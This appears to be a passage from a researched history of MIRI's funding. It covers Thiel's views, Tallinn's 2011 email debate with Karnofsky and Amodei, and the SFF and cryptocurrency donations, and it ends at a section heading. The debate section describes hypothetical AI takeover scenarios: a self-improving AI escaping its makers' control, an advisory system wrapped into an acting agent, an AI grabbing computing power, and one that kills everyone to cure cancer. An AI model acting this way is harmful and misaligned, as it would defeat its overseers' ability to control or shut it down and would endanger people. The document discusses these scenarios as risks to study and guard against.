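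MIRI's associations and tone had changed by 2015. It had sold the Summit and dropped the word "Singularity", and Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* dates the field's separation from transhumanism to the years after 2013. MIRI's ambition to build an AI had also faded. In notes of a February 2011 conversation, published by Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky still hoped to make the contacts he needed for a team that would build a Friendly AI. By 2015 his colleagues were writing about logic and probability. A donor who had wanted MIRI to build an AI could reasonably have lost interest.

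But "Luddite" is the wrong word for MIRI in 2015. The mission statement in its tax returns for 2013 to 2015 still allowed it to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary. The word fits MIRI much better after its turn to policy in 2023. MIRI now says the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. Thiel is probably attributing some of this later position to the MIRI of 2015, although by "camp" he may have meant the wider social scene rather than MIRI's staff.

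Thiel's general theory of technology gives him a reason to remember it this way. In an August 2024 podcast with Joe Rogan, partly transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he argued that science had stagnated for fifty years partly because people were frightened of what it could do. His main example was nuclear weapons. On this view, people who want to restrain AI are acting on the same fear. But he also thought Silicon Valley's promises would most likely end badly, called the frightening account of AI "way more compelling", and said that the effective altruists and "luddites", whom he disliked, were winning the arguments. He objected to their remedy of worldwide control of computing power, which sounded "even worse" to him than AI itself.

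He put this far more harshly on 15 September 2025, in the first of a series of private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes recordings obtained by the *Washington Post*. Thiel said that the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been an evil scientist, while today's would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was then promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and calling for an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, so Thiel was attacking a position that Yudkowsky did hold by 2025, though the institute had not held it when Thiel stopped funding it ten years earlier.

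## What did Jaan Tallinn think the money would buy?

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, hoped his money would lead to tools for making advanced AI safe. When he explained his giving in 2011, he valued MIRI mainly for pointing out the danger, and he admitted he knew little about its research.

Tallinn first read the argument for that danger in Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias. The argument was that an AI that could improve its own design might use each improvement to make the next one, until its makers could no longer switch it off. Tallinn said in 2011 that MIRI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, though Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces his concern to his early investment in DeepMind.

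Jaan Tallinn looked for flaws in the argument. According to notes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, MIRI's staff told him in February 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal. Tallinn found none and became a donor.

Karnofsky doubted that MIRI's work would help, but said a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email until 24 June. They agreed to publish the emails with an edited paraphrase of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), and the result is the fullest record of a major donor defending MIRI to a sceptic.

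### Tallinn's case and the objections to it

Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" at 10% or more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual task. He reasoned that human intelligence had transformed the planet within 100,000 years, so machines as far above people as people are above insects would surely transform it again. He gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, a timing estimate Karnofsky thought reasonable.

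The next premise was that nobody could undo a mistake. Tallinn worried most about a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful before people have time to react. Safety research would therefore have to come first.

Karnofsky replied that better tools would probably come before AGI and make MIRI's work redundant. He expected people working with computers to outperform computers alone for a long time, including at studying intelligence. An AI that could only do philosophy, for example, might quickly reproduce all of MIRI's work and go much further. He thought anyone developing knowledge useful only once society could build AGI would almost certainly be overtaken in this way. Tallinn accepted that this could happen, but he wasn't willing to rely on it without a plausible account of how a team with such tools would come about. The developers of specialised AI he had met were mostly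 unaware of the safety problem.

Tallinn also thought that starting too early was better than doing nothing. When Karnofsky compared MIRI's task to designing Facebook before the internet existed, Tallinn answered that he felt like someone with a terminal disease looking for a cure. Tallinn's comparison explains his urgency, but it supports starting early only if the search has some chance of success, which Karnofsky doubted. Karnofsky also pointed out that the money could go to other important problems.

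Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei's more fundamental objection was that this assumed far too much understanding of the situation. He thought there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like the one they imagined, and the steps that seemed to defuse it might set it off. He considered the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened. He also suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might produce insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems within a few years. Tallinn expected such insights to come from neuroscientists and start-ups, with Google as a possible exception.

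Amodei was right about the technology. Progress came from training large neural networks, much of it at big companies, and owed little to MIRI's theorems about ideal reasoners. The worry behind MIRI's work has lasted better than its mathematical framework, and Amodei later built a company that presents AI safety as its purpose.

Finally, Tallinn vouched for MIRI's staff. They had few technical credentials, and Karnofsky was struggling to evaluate them. Tallinn said he had programmed for most of his life and could tell from talking to them that they were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He knew of only two to five groups like MIRI in the world.

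Karnofsky wanted a test of MIRI's ability that did not depend on anyone's impressions. He argued that if MIRI had rare insights into AI, it should be able to turn some of them into harmless products, such as software for speech recognition or translation. These would bring in money and prestige, and they would hold the staff to a standard other than their own intuitions. When he had raised this in February, the staff answered that spreading general knowledge about building AGI could help someone build a dangerous one first. Tallinn instead answered that nobody would require a cure for a terminal disease to have a second use. This is a good reason not to demand products for their own sake, but Karnofsky wanted them as evidence of ability, and Tallinn could offer only his own judgment instead.

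### What he thought MIRI had produced

Karnofsky first asked whether MIRI had produced specific papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn replied, "My knowledge of SIAI's research output is limited." He thought MIRI's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, and he valued the Singularity Summit as a place to spread the idea. He cited Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if they found it annoying to admit he was right.

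This is a weak argument for further donations, because MIRI had already pointed out the problem. A LessWrong reader similarly wrote in the discussion *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* that if a specialised AI could later outdo MIRI's research, then 99% of MIRI's value lay in identifying the problem, which it had already done.

For the future, Tallinn wanted tools, which he considered clearly more valuable than awareness. His example was a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect. He thought MIRI had enough money for its current activities and wanted it to work out how more funding could widen the search for answers.

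Tallinn came closest to asking for mathematics in a remark about AI systems that can rewrite their own code. He said it would be very hard to ensure that such a system had no harmful side effects, and that this created a need for "reflectively consistent decision theory". This means rules for making choices that an agent would still endorse after examining its own reasoning. MIRI was already working on this, and it later became part of agent foundations. Tallinn therefore supported some mathematics two years before it became MIRI's main work, but as one possible tool among several.

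### The AI that only gives advice

Most of the emails concerned a hypothetical system that Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI", or GMAGI. Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car. Similarly, GMAGI would take a user's goal, predict the result of each possible action from a fixed set of data, score the results against the goal, and report the best action. The user could then add constraints and ask again.

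Karnofsky thought the first AGI was overwhelmingly likely to take this form, because nearly all existing software did. A greedy or malicious owner could still use it to take over the world, but that owner would ignore MIRI's research on friendliness, and a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people would not need the research. Karnofsky later made this idea central to his 2012 critique of MIRI.

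Tallinn had three main replies. The first was that anyone could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a short program that repeatedly asked it for the best action and then took that action. He imagined a program asking which data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably possible but didn't think sensible people would be tempted to do it.

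The second reply was that developers would use an early AGI as a programmer, because programming talent is always scarce, and would have it improve its own code or write another AI. Karnofsky thought the AGI's owners would ask for weapons or medical advances first, and might be afraid to let the system modify itself beyond recognition.

The third concerned the prediction step, which Tallinn thought hid all the difficulties. A system facing a very hard question might look for more computing power to answer it, with harmful side effects. Karnofsky saw no reason why a calculation should interfere with the world. People can imagine the consequences of an action without performing it, and he expected programmers to copy the human method of prediction onto better hardware. One LessWrong reader sided with Tallinn and added that if GMAGI predicts the effects of each possible answer and picks the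 answer with the best effects, it is already an agent pursuing a goal.

Tallinn predicted how people would use AI better than Karnofsky did. Companies first sold chatbots that only answered questions, then connected them to other software, let them take actions and put them to work as programmers. Neither man foresaw how developers would build such systems. Karnofsky expected developers to work out how humans make predictions and then write that down as an algorithm, but they trained neural networks on huge amounts of text without that understanding.

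### Did they disagree about facts or about uncertainty?

Karnofsky concluded that his differences with Tallinn had more to do with philosophy and social science than with computing. The philosophical differences were about how to quantify uncertainty, judge claims with many parts and act on low probabilities, while the social science differences were about intuitions for how people would use AI. Tallinn instead thought that one concrete disagreement, about the probability of the GMAGI scenario, was enough to explain why they valued MIRI's work so differently.

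Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as near-certainty, 99% or more, that the first AGI would be an adviser, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. Each added condition lowers the chance that all are true, so three independent claims that are each 80% likely have only a 51% chance of all being true. Tallinn gave Karnofsky's combination less than 10% because it had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% once he considered other evidence.

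Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position and that the same method could be used against MIRI, whose work would matter only if an AI improved itself, handled every subject and acted on its own before anyone had tools good enough to replace the research. He also thought GMAGI was only the most likely form of AGI. He gave more weight to the possibilities that specialised AI would overtake MIRI's work and that the whole framework was wrong for reasons nobody could yet see.

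| Question | Tallinn | Karnofsky | Type of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When might AGI arrive? | At least a 10% chance within 20 years | Found this reasonable | Almost none |
| Would the first AGI only give advice? | Very unlikely to stay that way | Overwhelmingly likely | Facts about future technology |
| Would its owners let it act or improve itself? | Yes, for competitive advantage | Probably not, if it was unsafe | Facts about human behaviour |
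| Would better tools overtake MIRI's work? | Possible, but unsafe to assume | The most likely outcome | Partly facts, partly caution |
| Who has to prove their case? | Those who say the work can't help | Those who say it can | How to act under uncertainty |

The last row of the table probably had more influence on who gave money than the factual questions that took up most of the emails, which nobody could check in 2011. Tallinn wrote that GMAGI would count against MIRI only if it was overwhelmingly likely to come first, was very unlikely to lead to another kind of AGI, had no side effects, and left no significant part of MIRI's work applicable. He would still have had reason to give if Karnofsky had persuaded him that the scenario had a 50% chance. Karnofsky wanted positive evidence that the team and its approach were good, so his summary explains their different decisions better than Tallinn's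 does.

Tallinn thought the danger was far from tiny, and he was not relying on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Karnofsky had rejected that kind of argument in February, calling it a "Pascal's Mugging" after the thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by promising an astronomical reward, and MIRI's staff agreed with him. However, a 10% chance of disaster does not mean that a donation has a 10% chance of preventing it. Donors most needed an estimate of how much MIRI's work would lower the risk, and Tallinn never made one.

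One LessWrong reader complained that the two men kept talking past each other and said somebody needed to formalise the problem of Friendly AI. MIRI set out to do that in 2013.

### How Tallinn's money reached MIRI

At first, Tallinn gave to MIRI directly, partly through his match with Evans. In 2017 he began giving much more through other organizations. He said in a 2018 interview that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make money worthless, so it made sense to spend it sooner.

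Tallinn's first intermediary was BERI, which the mathematician and former MIRI researcher Andrew Critch founded in 2017 to help institutions working on existential risks. Tallinn asked it to help him in a similar way. That December he gave about $5 million to its grants programme, according to the *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and BERI gave MIRI $100,000 in the same month. In 2020 MIRI announced that it had been granted another $300,000 by BERI, half of what MIRI had expected. By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

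SFF grew out of BERI and started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's grants programme, which Tallinn had funded. It now mainly organises applications and evaluations for rich donors, who then pay the grants themselves.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) explains how this works. For every applicant, each evaluator enters a curve showing how valuable an extra dollar would be at each level of funding. The donor enters similar curves for how much money to entrust to each evaluator's judgment. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and the donor can adjust the result. The system favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, so a charity that divides opinion, as MIRI does, can do well with a single strong supporter.

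The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these awards for MIRI's general support:

| Round | From Tallinn | From others |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $280,000 | $40,000 from Jed McCaleb, $20,000 from SFF's own fund |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | None |
| 2024 | $54,000 | None |
| 2025 | $1,607,000, mostly as a matching pledge | None |

MIRI was Tallinn's largest grantee in the first 2020 round. In the second, only the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, received more. That year, MIRI's leaders lost hope in their newer research. From 2021 to 2023, SFF listed no general grants to MIRI, only money for AI Impacts, probably because the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 had left MIRI with plenty of money, though Tallinn may also have had other reasons.

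Tallinn's part in funding the mathematics was fairly small. MIRI's October 2025 total for him, its total for BERI and the $843,000 that he and SFF's own fund awarded in 2020 add up to about $3 million. That is roughly the most he could have contributed before MIRI turned to policy. He probably gave less, because some of BERI's money came from other people and MIRI's total for him may already include some SFF grants. Open Philanthropy had paid about three times that $3 million by the end of 2020.

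Tallinn delegated many of his decisions, often to people close to MIRI. Evaluators in the 2019 and 2020 rounds included Critch and Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong. According to a reply that appears to be from Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he found his collaborators in the Bay Area because almost everyone who knew anything about AI safety was there when he became interested in it.

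The overlap was greatest in 2025, when Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were both evaluators. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that their six-person panel recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's award. A panel of three, which included the donor and writer Zvi Mowshowitz, recommended the other $1,561,000.

Tallinn has also let individuals give his money away with very few conditions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit.

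### How his views and his giving changed

By 2018 Tallinn was less certain about how AI might go wrong, and he said he missed the days when there was one fairly crisp idea of the danger. He still thought a self-improving AI could escape control in a laboratory accident, the scenario he had defended in 2011. But he now also took seriously the possibility that neural networks would reach or exceed human abilities but be too opaque to understand their own workings. In that case there would be no sudden takeoff, but the world could become unstable because people would no longer be its best planners.

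Tallinn described his strategy as cultivating variety by giving seed money to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, then giving more to those who stayed and became productive. Over about ten years, he had supported 10 to 20 organisations and projects. This fits his remark to Karnofsky that the world needed many research teams with different tactics. It also means he could have funded MIRI without believing its approach was the best one.

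Tallinn had also found a better answer to Karnofsky's argument about commercial products. He now gave almost entirely to nonprofits, because an organisation that pursues both profit and the good of the world has to sacrifice some of one for the other. One exception was Faculty, a London AI company. Kahn reported that Tallinn gave it cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 in 2018 and 2020 to make current AI systems fairer and easier to understand. Tallinn thought the same techniques might reveal the intentions of a system smarter than people. He was paying for the kind of work on current systems that MIRI had declined to do.

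Tallinn also seems to have moved towards Amodei's worry about unintended harm. In what appears to be his reply in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, he warns that negative side effects could cancel the expected benefit of nearly any project meant to improve the distant future. Such projects often depend on several steps of cause and effect, any of which can go wrong.

Meanwhile, Tallinn's giving grew. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* publicly committed him to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of Ethereum. For 2021 this came to $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million. For 2024 it came to $42 million, and he reported grants of $51 million. SFF's 2024 round awarded MIRI $54,000, about a thousandth of the grants he reported for that year.

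Tallinn still funds mathematical work on alignment, but mostly by researchers outside MIRI's own programme. In SFF's 2025 round, he funded Sam Eisenstat's research programme ($593,000), the independent researchers John Wentworth ($258,000) and James Payor ($202,000), the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory ($140,000), and two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network ($244,000). These awards total $1.44 million, nearly as much as MIRI's award that year and about 4% of the round. MIRI received half of Eisenstat's grant on his behalf.

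The 2026 round had no general grant for MIRI. It awarded $910,000 to Eisenstat, Payor and the Agent Foundations Field Network, of which $111,000 came from Tallinn and $799,000 from Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. These amounts are weak evidence of what Tallinn thinks of the mathematics, because the evaluators can recommend projects outside his stated priorities.

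## How did cryptocurrency gains become research funding?

Tallinn tied the size of his pledge to the price of ether, but other donors gave cryptocurrency directly. MIRI sold most of it and spent the dollars on salaries, workshops and offices. The large gifts between 2013 and 2021 totaled about $23.7 million, including $20 million in May 2021.

| Date | Donor | What they gave | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
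| Late 2013 | Jed McCaleb | XRP | $525,000 |
| May 2017 | Anonymous investor outside the US | Ether | $1.01M |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $763,970 |
| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| December 2017 | Marius van Voorden | Cryptocurrency | $59,251 |
| 2018 | Anonymous investor in Canada | Probably cryptocurrency | $1.02M |
| May 2021 | Anonymous investor, probably the Canadian | 3,001 MKR | $15,592,829 |
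| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | 1,050 ether | $4,378,159 |

The table omits small gifts and the matching donation that three poker players made in bitcoin in 2017. The listed gifts up to 2018 total $3.7 million, about an eighth of MIRI's contributions and grants from 2013 to 2020. Cryptocurrency funded a modest part of MIRI's work in the years when it prioritized mathematics, and a much larger part of its later work.

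### Jed McCaleb's XRP and the first research team

McCaleb founded Mt. Gox, an early exchange for trading bitcoin and dollars, before he created Ripple, whose currency is XRP. In late 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, decided that MIRI should accept XRP as well as bitcoin and asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied that he had already been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* quotes Muehlhauser as saying he hadn't known that McCaleb was "a fan of MIRI's research".

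That remark is the most direct evidence that any of the large cryptocurrency donors cared about the research in particular. But it is Muehlhauser's description, and he didn't say which results McCaleb liked or whether McCaleb had read the papers.

MIRI (2014) announced the gift on 18 January, but McCaleb probably made it a few weeks earlier. MIRI later wrote that the price of XRP rose sharply soon after the donation. In its fundraising appeal, *MIRI’s Winter 2013 Matching Challenge*, it told supporters that bitcoin and XRP had both "recently jumped in value". If MIRI was describing the same rise both times, the gift came before the end of 2013.

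When MIRI said the gift made up a third of its 2013 contributions, it was counting from March 2013 to February 2014, because winter donations often arrive late. It raised about $1.57 million in those twelve months, excluding donated services, and the XRP was 33% of that. The gift would be 39% of the $1.33 million that MIRI reported to the tax authorities for the calendar year.

Of all the cryptocurrency gifts, McCaleb's has the clearest connection to MIRI's mathematical research. It equalled three-quarters of what MIRI spent in 2013, enough to change what MIRI could do. MIRI said that the XRP and the winter fundraiser together should pay for the beginnings of a full-time Friendly AI research team, and Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that he would use the money to help hire mathematicians. By April 2014, MIRI had three full-time researchers.

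MIRI first had to turn the XRP into money it could spend. It exchanged some for dollars and bitcoin, kept a large part as an investment, and offered some to its supporters. MIRI said it made the offer because it held more XRP than was sensible for a diversified portfolio and wanted more people to use Ripple. The second reason was awkward because McCaleb was still a director of Ripple Labs, the company behind the network, so MIRI was promoting a donor's product to people who trusted its advice.

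By 27 March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for roughly $227,000. At that rate, the whole gift would have brought in about $900,000. MIRI's 2014 tax figures, published by ProPublica, include a net loss of $129,329 on asset sales. Falling XRP prices may explain the loss.

McCaleb's lifetime total of $773,137 is $248,000 more than this gift was worth. He may have made other gifts, or MIRI may have credited matching money to him. MIRI also owns 979,542 lumens, the currency of McCaleb's later network, Stellar, but has not named the donor. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*, the lumens lost about 40% of their value that year, falling from roughly $327,000 to $196,000. The risk of such losses gives a charity that pays salaries in dollars good reason to sell cryptocurrency gifts quickly.

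### Why donors gave tokens instead of dollars

Early cryptocurrency holders often had most of their wealth in one asset whose price could multiply or collapse within months. Giving some away after a sharp rise was easier than giving up savings from a salary, and it left the donor less exposed to a fall. The largest cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI mostly followed such rises, and MIRI attributed its unusual income in 2017 to a market high that December.

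American donors had another reason to donate their tokens directly instead of selling them first. US tax law treats cryptocurrency as property, so an owner who sells it at a profit normally owes tax on the gain. If the owner gives it to a public charity such as MIRI instead, nobody pays that tax, because the charity is exempt when it sells. A donor who has held the cryptocurrency for more than a year can also deduct its full market value from their taxable income.

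Suppose an American programmer wants to give MIRI ether that she bought years ago for $10,000 and that is now worth $1 million. She pays the top federal rates of 2021, which were 20% on long-term gains and 37% on ordinary income, and she earns enough to use the whole charitable deduction.

If she sells first, her gain is $990,000 and she owes $198,000 in tax. She gives MIRI the remaining $802,000. If she gives the ether directly, MIRI can sell it and keep the full $1 million.

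| | Sell, then give the cash | Give the ether |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the gain | $198,000 | $0 |
| Amount MIRI receives | $802,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Income tax she saves through the deduction | $296,740 | $370,000 |

In both cases she ends up with no ether. The direct gift brings MIRI $198,000 more and leaves her $73,260 better off, so the US government collects $271,260 less. Including state taxes and a smaller federal tax on investment income would make the difference larger.

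The advantage grows with the size of the gain. If she had paid $900,000 for the same ether, she would have owed only $20,000 in tax when she sold it. The rule favours people who bought early and became rich, as many of the first Ethereum investors did.

A donor can normally deduct this kind of gift against at most 30% of one year's income, carrying any excess forward for up to five years. Someone with a fortune in tokens but a small salary may never use the full deduction, although they still avoid the tax on the gain.

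Any charity that accepted ether could have offered the same donor the same benefit, but MIRI was ready early. By the end of 2013 it accepted bitcoin and XRP and sent tax receipts to donors who gave their names. It also had an audience among programmers and technology investors who had already read about AI risk, and cryptocurrency made some of them much richer. In its review of its 2013 fundraising, MIRI wrote that it was still very hard to win donors who had not already spent a long time with effective altruism, rationality or the arguments about advanced AI.

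The US exemption probably doesn't explain the largest gifts, which made up most of MIRI's cryptocurrency income. According to MIRI, the share of its support that came from outside the US rose from 20% in 2016 to 42% in 2017, mostly because of the anonymous $1.01 million gift. The 2018 donor was in Canada and was probably also the 2021 MKR donor. Tax relief in their own countries may have mattered to these donors, and MIRI had been working since late 2016 to make it available to foreign supporters.

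### The boom of 2017

The first seven-figure gift came in May 2017. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called it the largest donation MIRI had received and announced four new full-time researchers, including Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, and Demski, who later wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant. The gift arrived while the mathematical team was growing, but MIRI did not say that it paid for these researchers.

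Most of the rest came in December, near the top of the market. MIRI received 66% of that month's fundraiser in cryptocurrency. Buterin's donation of ether, the largest of the campaign, came towards the very end.

MIRI's estimate that cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the year's contributions seems slightly low. The four largest cryptocurrency gifts, including the poker players' money, already come to 42% of the $5.85 million total. Two-thirds of the December fundraiser plus the May gift would be about $2.66 million, or 45%. MIRI may have left the smaller cryptocurrency donations out of its estimate.

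MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, little more than a third of what it raised. It had planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018, but with so much money left over it spent just over $3.75 million. According to MIRI, the largest part of the extra money went on recruitment, including workshops that introduced programmers to AI risk. Nine research interns cost about $170,000. Securing and renovating a larger office cost roughly $300,000 more than planned, and MIRI gave raises to some staff whose pay was well below market rates.

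The 2017 windfall funded research mainly by paying for MIRI's growth. Some of this helped the mathematicians, but MIRI was recruiting largely for its newer software research, which needed more people and was easier to hire for than agent foundations. Donors who gave ether in December 2017 because they admired the published theorems may therefore have funded private software work in Haskell.

### The gift from Canada

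In 2018 a donor whom MIRI called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2" gave $1.02 million through Rethink Charity Forward, which had recently set up a fund to give MIRI's Canadian supporters tax relief. It was the largest donation MIRI had received from an individual, slightly larger than the anonymous gift of the previous year.

MIRI did not say whether this money arrived as cryptocurrency. It probably did, because cryptocurrency made up about $1.2 million, or 23%, of that year's contributions, and MIRI described no other gift that could account for most of that amount. Cryptocurrency donations were still about $1.2 million lower than in 2017, after prices had fallen.

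### Two gifts in May 2021

The third boom brought in far more. An anonymous investor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry voting rights in MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that runs a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value). MKR's own price can rise and fall. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, about $5,196 each. The day before MIRI announced that gift, Buterin sent MIRI 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 each. MIRI described his donation as a surprise.

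The balances in MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) imply that the MKR was worth $16,085,297 when MIRI received it, so MIRI lost about 3%, or $492,000, before it finished selling. Selling the MKR was much less risky than MIRI's decision in 2014 to keep a large part of McCaleb's XRP as an investment.

The MKR probably came from the Canadian who donated in 2018, although MIRI attributed it to the 2017 donor when it announced the gift. The 2017 and 2018 gifts were so close in size that someone writing in 2021 could easily have confused them, and by November 2024 MIRI was listing the donors as different people.

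### A gift that MIRI could spend only slowly

The yearly limit on the MKR gift, $2.5 million until 2024, left $5,592,829 for 2025.

MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018. At that rate, the MKR gift would have covered two-thirds of its costs from the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, and Buterin's ether could have covered the remaining $1.25 million a year for the first three and a half years. MIRI would then have needed about $600,000 from its reserves in 2024, and the last part of the MKR gift would have paid for another year and a half. Together the two gifts could have kept MIRI running at its 2018 size into 2026, even if it had raised no other money and published no new results.

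By 2021 MIRI had grown, so the money covered a smaller share of its costs. The table below shows how much of the gift became available each year and how much MIRI spent in total, on research and on outreach. MIRI's accounts don't show which projects the gift funded. They list the last instalment as about $6.1 million instead of $5.6 million because they use the value of the MKR when it arrived.

| Year | Released from the gift | Total spending | Research | Outreach |
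|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.5M | $6.8M | | |
| 2022 | $2.5M | $5.4M | $3.6M | $0.2M |
| 2023 | $2.5M | $7.1M | $5.1M | $0.9M |
| 2024 | $2.5M | $6.5M | $3.2M | $1.8M |
| 2025 | $6.1M | $7.7M | $1.8M | $3.8M |

The donor restricted when MIRI could spend the money, but not what it could spend it on. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists the balance as "time restricted", separately from money that other donors had set aside for AI Impacts. A donor who wanted to fund only mathematics could have made that a condition, and MIRI would have had to follow it or ask for it to be changed. Without that condition, MIRI could use the gift for policy and public communication once its priorities changed. The largest instalment became available in 2025, when MIRI spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research.

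The donor has not publicly explained the limit. The limit stopped MIRI from expanding quickly on a single windfall and running out of money a year or two later, a reasonable worry about any small charity that suddenly receives several times its annual budget. It also let MIRI count on the next instalment without persuading anyone that the last one had produced results. This is a strength for research that might take decades, but it removed a regular occasion for the donor to ask what the research had achieved.

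MIRI still faced some risk after selling the tokens, because it put part of its reserves into shares. Its investments lost $2.1 million in 2022, then earned about $4.8 million over the next three years.

### What Buterin has said about his reasons

Buterin was interested in AI safety before his December 2017 gift. In July 2016 he argued publicly that cryptocurrency designers and AI risk researchers face the same basic problem of how a simple system with fixed rules can control something much cleverer than itself. An AI told to cure cancer, for example, might decide that the surest way is to kill everyone. Blockchain designers likewise have to write rules that will still work when clever and greedy users look for loopholes. Tallinn commented on a draft.

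Buterin thought designers of automated organisations could use ideas about cooperation from decision theory. Two programs that could each gain by betraying the other might cooperate if each commits to running code that treats programs with the same commitment more favourably. His writing shows that he knew about this kind of problem and considered it useful, and MIRI's researchers were studying a closely related one, involving agents that can read each other's code. But he didn't discuss MIRI or assess any of its theorems.

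His later statements are about the danger of AI more generally. According to BeInCrypto, his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" defended technological progress but treated AI as a special case because advanced systems might decide to eliminate humanity. This is a reason to fund many organisations working on AI risk, not only MIRI.

Vitalik Buterin gave the fullest account of his 2021 donations in a post on X on 13 March 2026. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he wrote it to "make clear the record" about the Future of Life Institute, to which he had given a large sum in Shiba Inu (SHIB) tokens. The developers of several dog-themed cryptocurrencies had sent him large amounts of their tokens, hoping to use his name for marketing. At their peak, the tokens were worth more than $1 billion on paper.

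Buterin believed this was a bubble and hurried to get at the tokens before it burst. As MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) recounts, he sold some of them for ether and donated to several causes. He gave half of the remaining SHIB to Covid relief in India and half to the Future of Life Institute. He expected the institute could sell only $10 million to $25 million worth, but it raised about $500 million.

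He gave MIRI ether at the same time, so he may have used the proceeds of those sales, though MEXC's report does not mention MIRI. If he did, the money came from a fortune that Buterin had not sought and expected to lose, which would help explain why the gift surprised MIRI. Members of effective altruist investment groups had also tried to reach him shortly beforehand. He donated less than two days after their online discussions began, but one person involved wasn't sure that they had influenced him.

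In the same post, Buterin distanced himself from how the Future of Life Institute had used the money. The institute had moved into cultural and political campaigning for AI regulation, and he worried that coordinated political action with "big money pools" could easily have unintended results. He also thought AI safety would lose credibility around the world if people saw it as a way for particular companies or countries to dominate the technology. He preferred to fund open-source technology that makes society more resilient, such as better cybersecurity, secure hardware and tools for detecting pandemics.

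The post is weak evidence about what he wanted from MIRI, because he wrote it almost five years after his last large gift to MIRI and was criticising a different organisation. MIRI has since taken up political advocacy too, so he may have similar doubts about it, but that is an inference. He seems to have stopped giving. In May 2021, MIRI said he had previously given over $1 million. Subtracting that and the 1,050 ether from the lifetime total of $5,411,216 that MIRI published in April 2026 leaves at most about $33,000 for later gifts.

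The anonymous donors have said even less. MIRI called the MKR donor "a long-time supporter" but has published no explanation from that person or from the 2017 donor. Nothing public shows that either of them, or Buterin, had evaluated MIRI's mathematics before giving. They may have asked people who understood it, or known the researchers personally. Recent success probably didn't motivate the 2021 gifts, because MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their newer research by the end of 2020.

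## How did matched fundraisers work, and did they bring in extra money?

MIRI usually asked its ordinary supporters for money through matching challenges, in which a large donor promises to add a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. It ran at least seven between December 2005 and January 2014. MIRI told donors they could double their impact, but most of the matching money probably came from people who would have given it to MIRI anyway.

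### The challenges from 2005 to 2013

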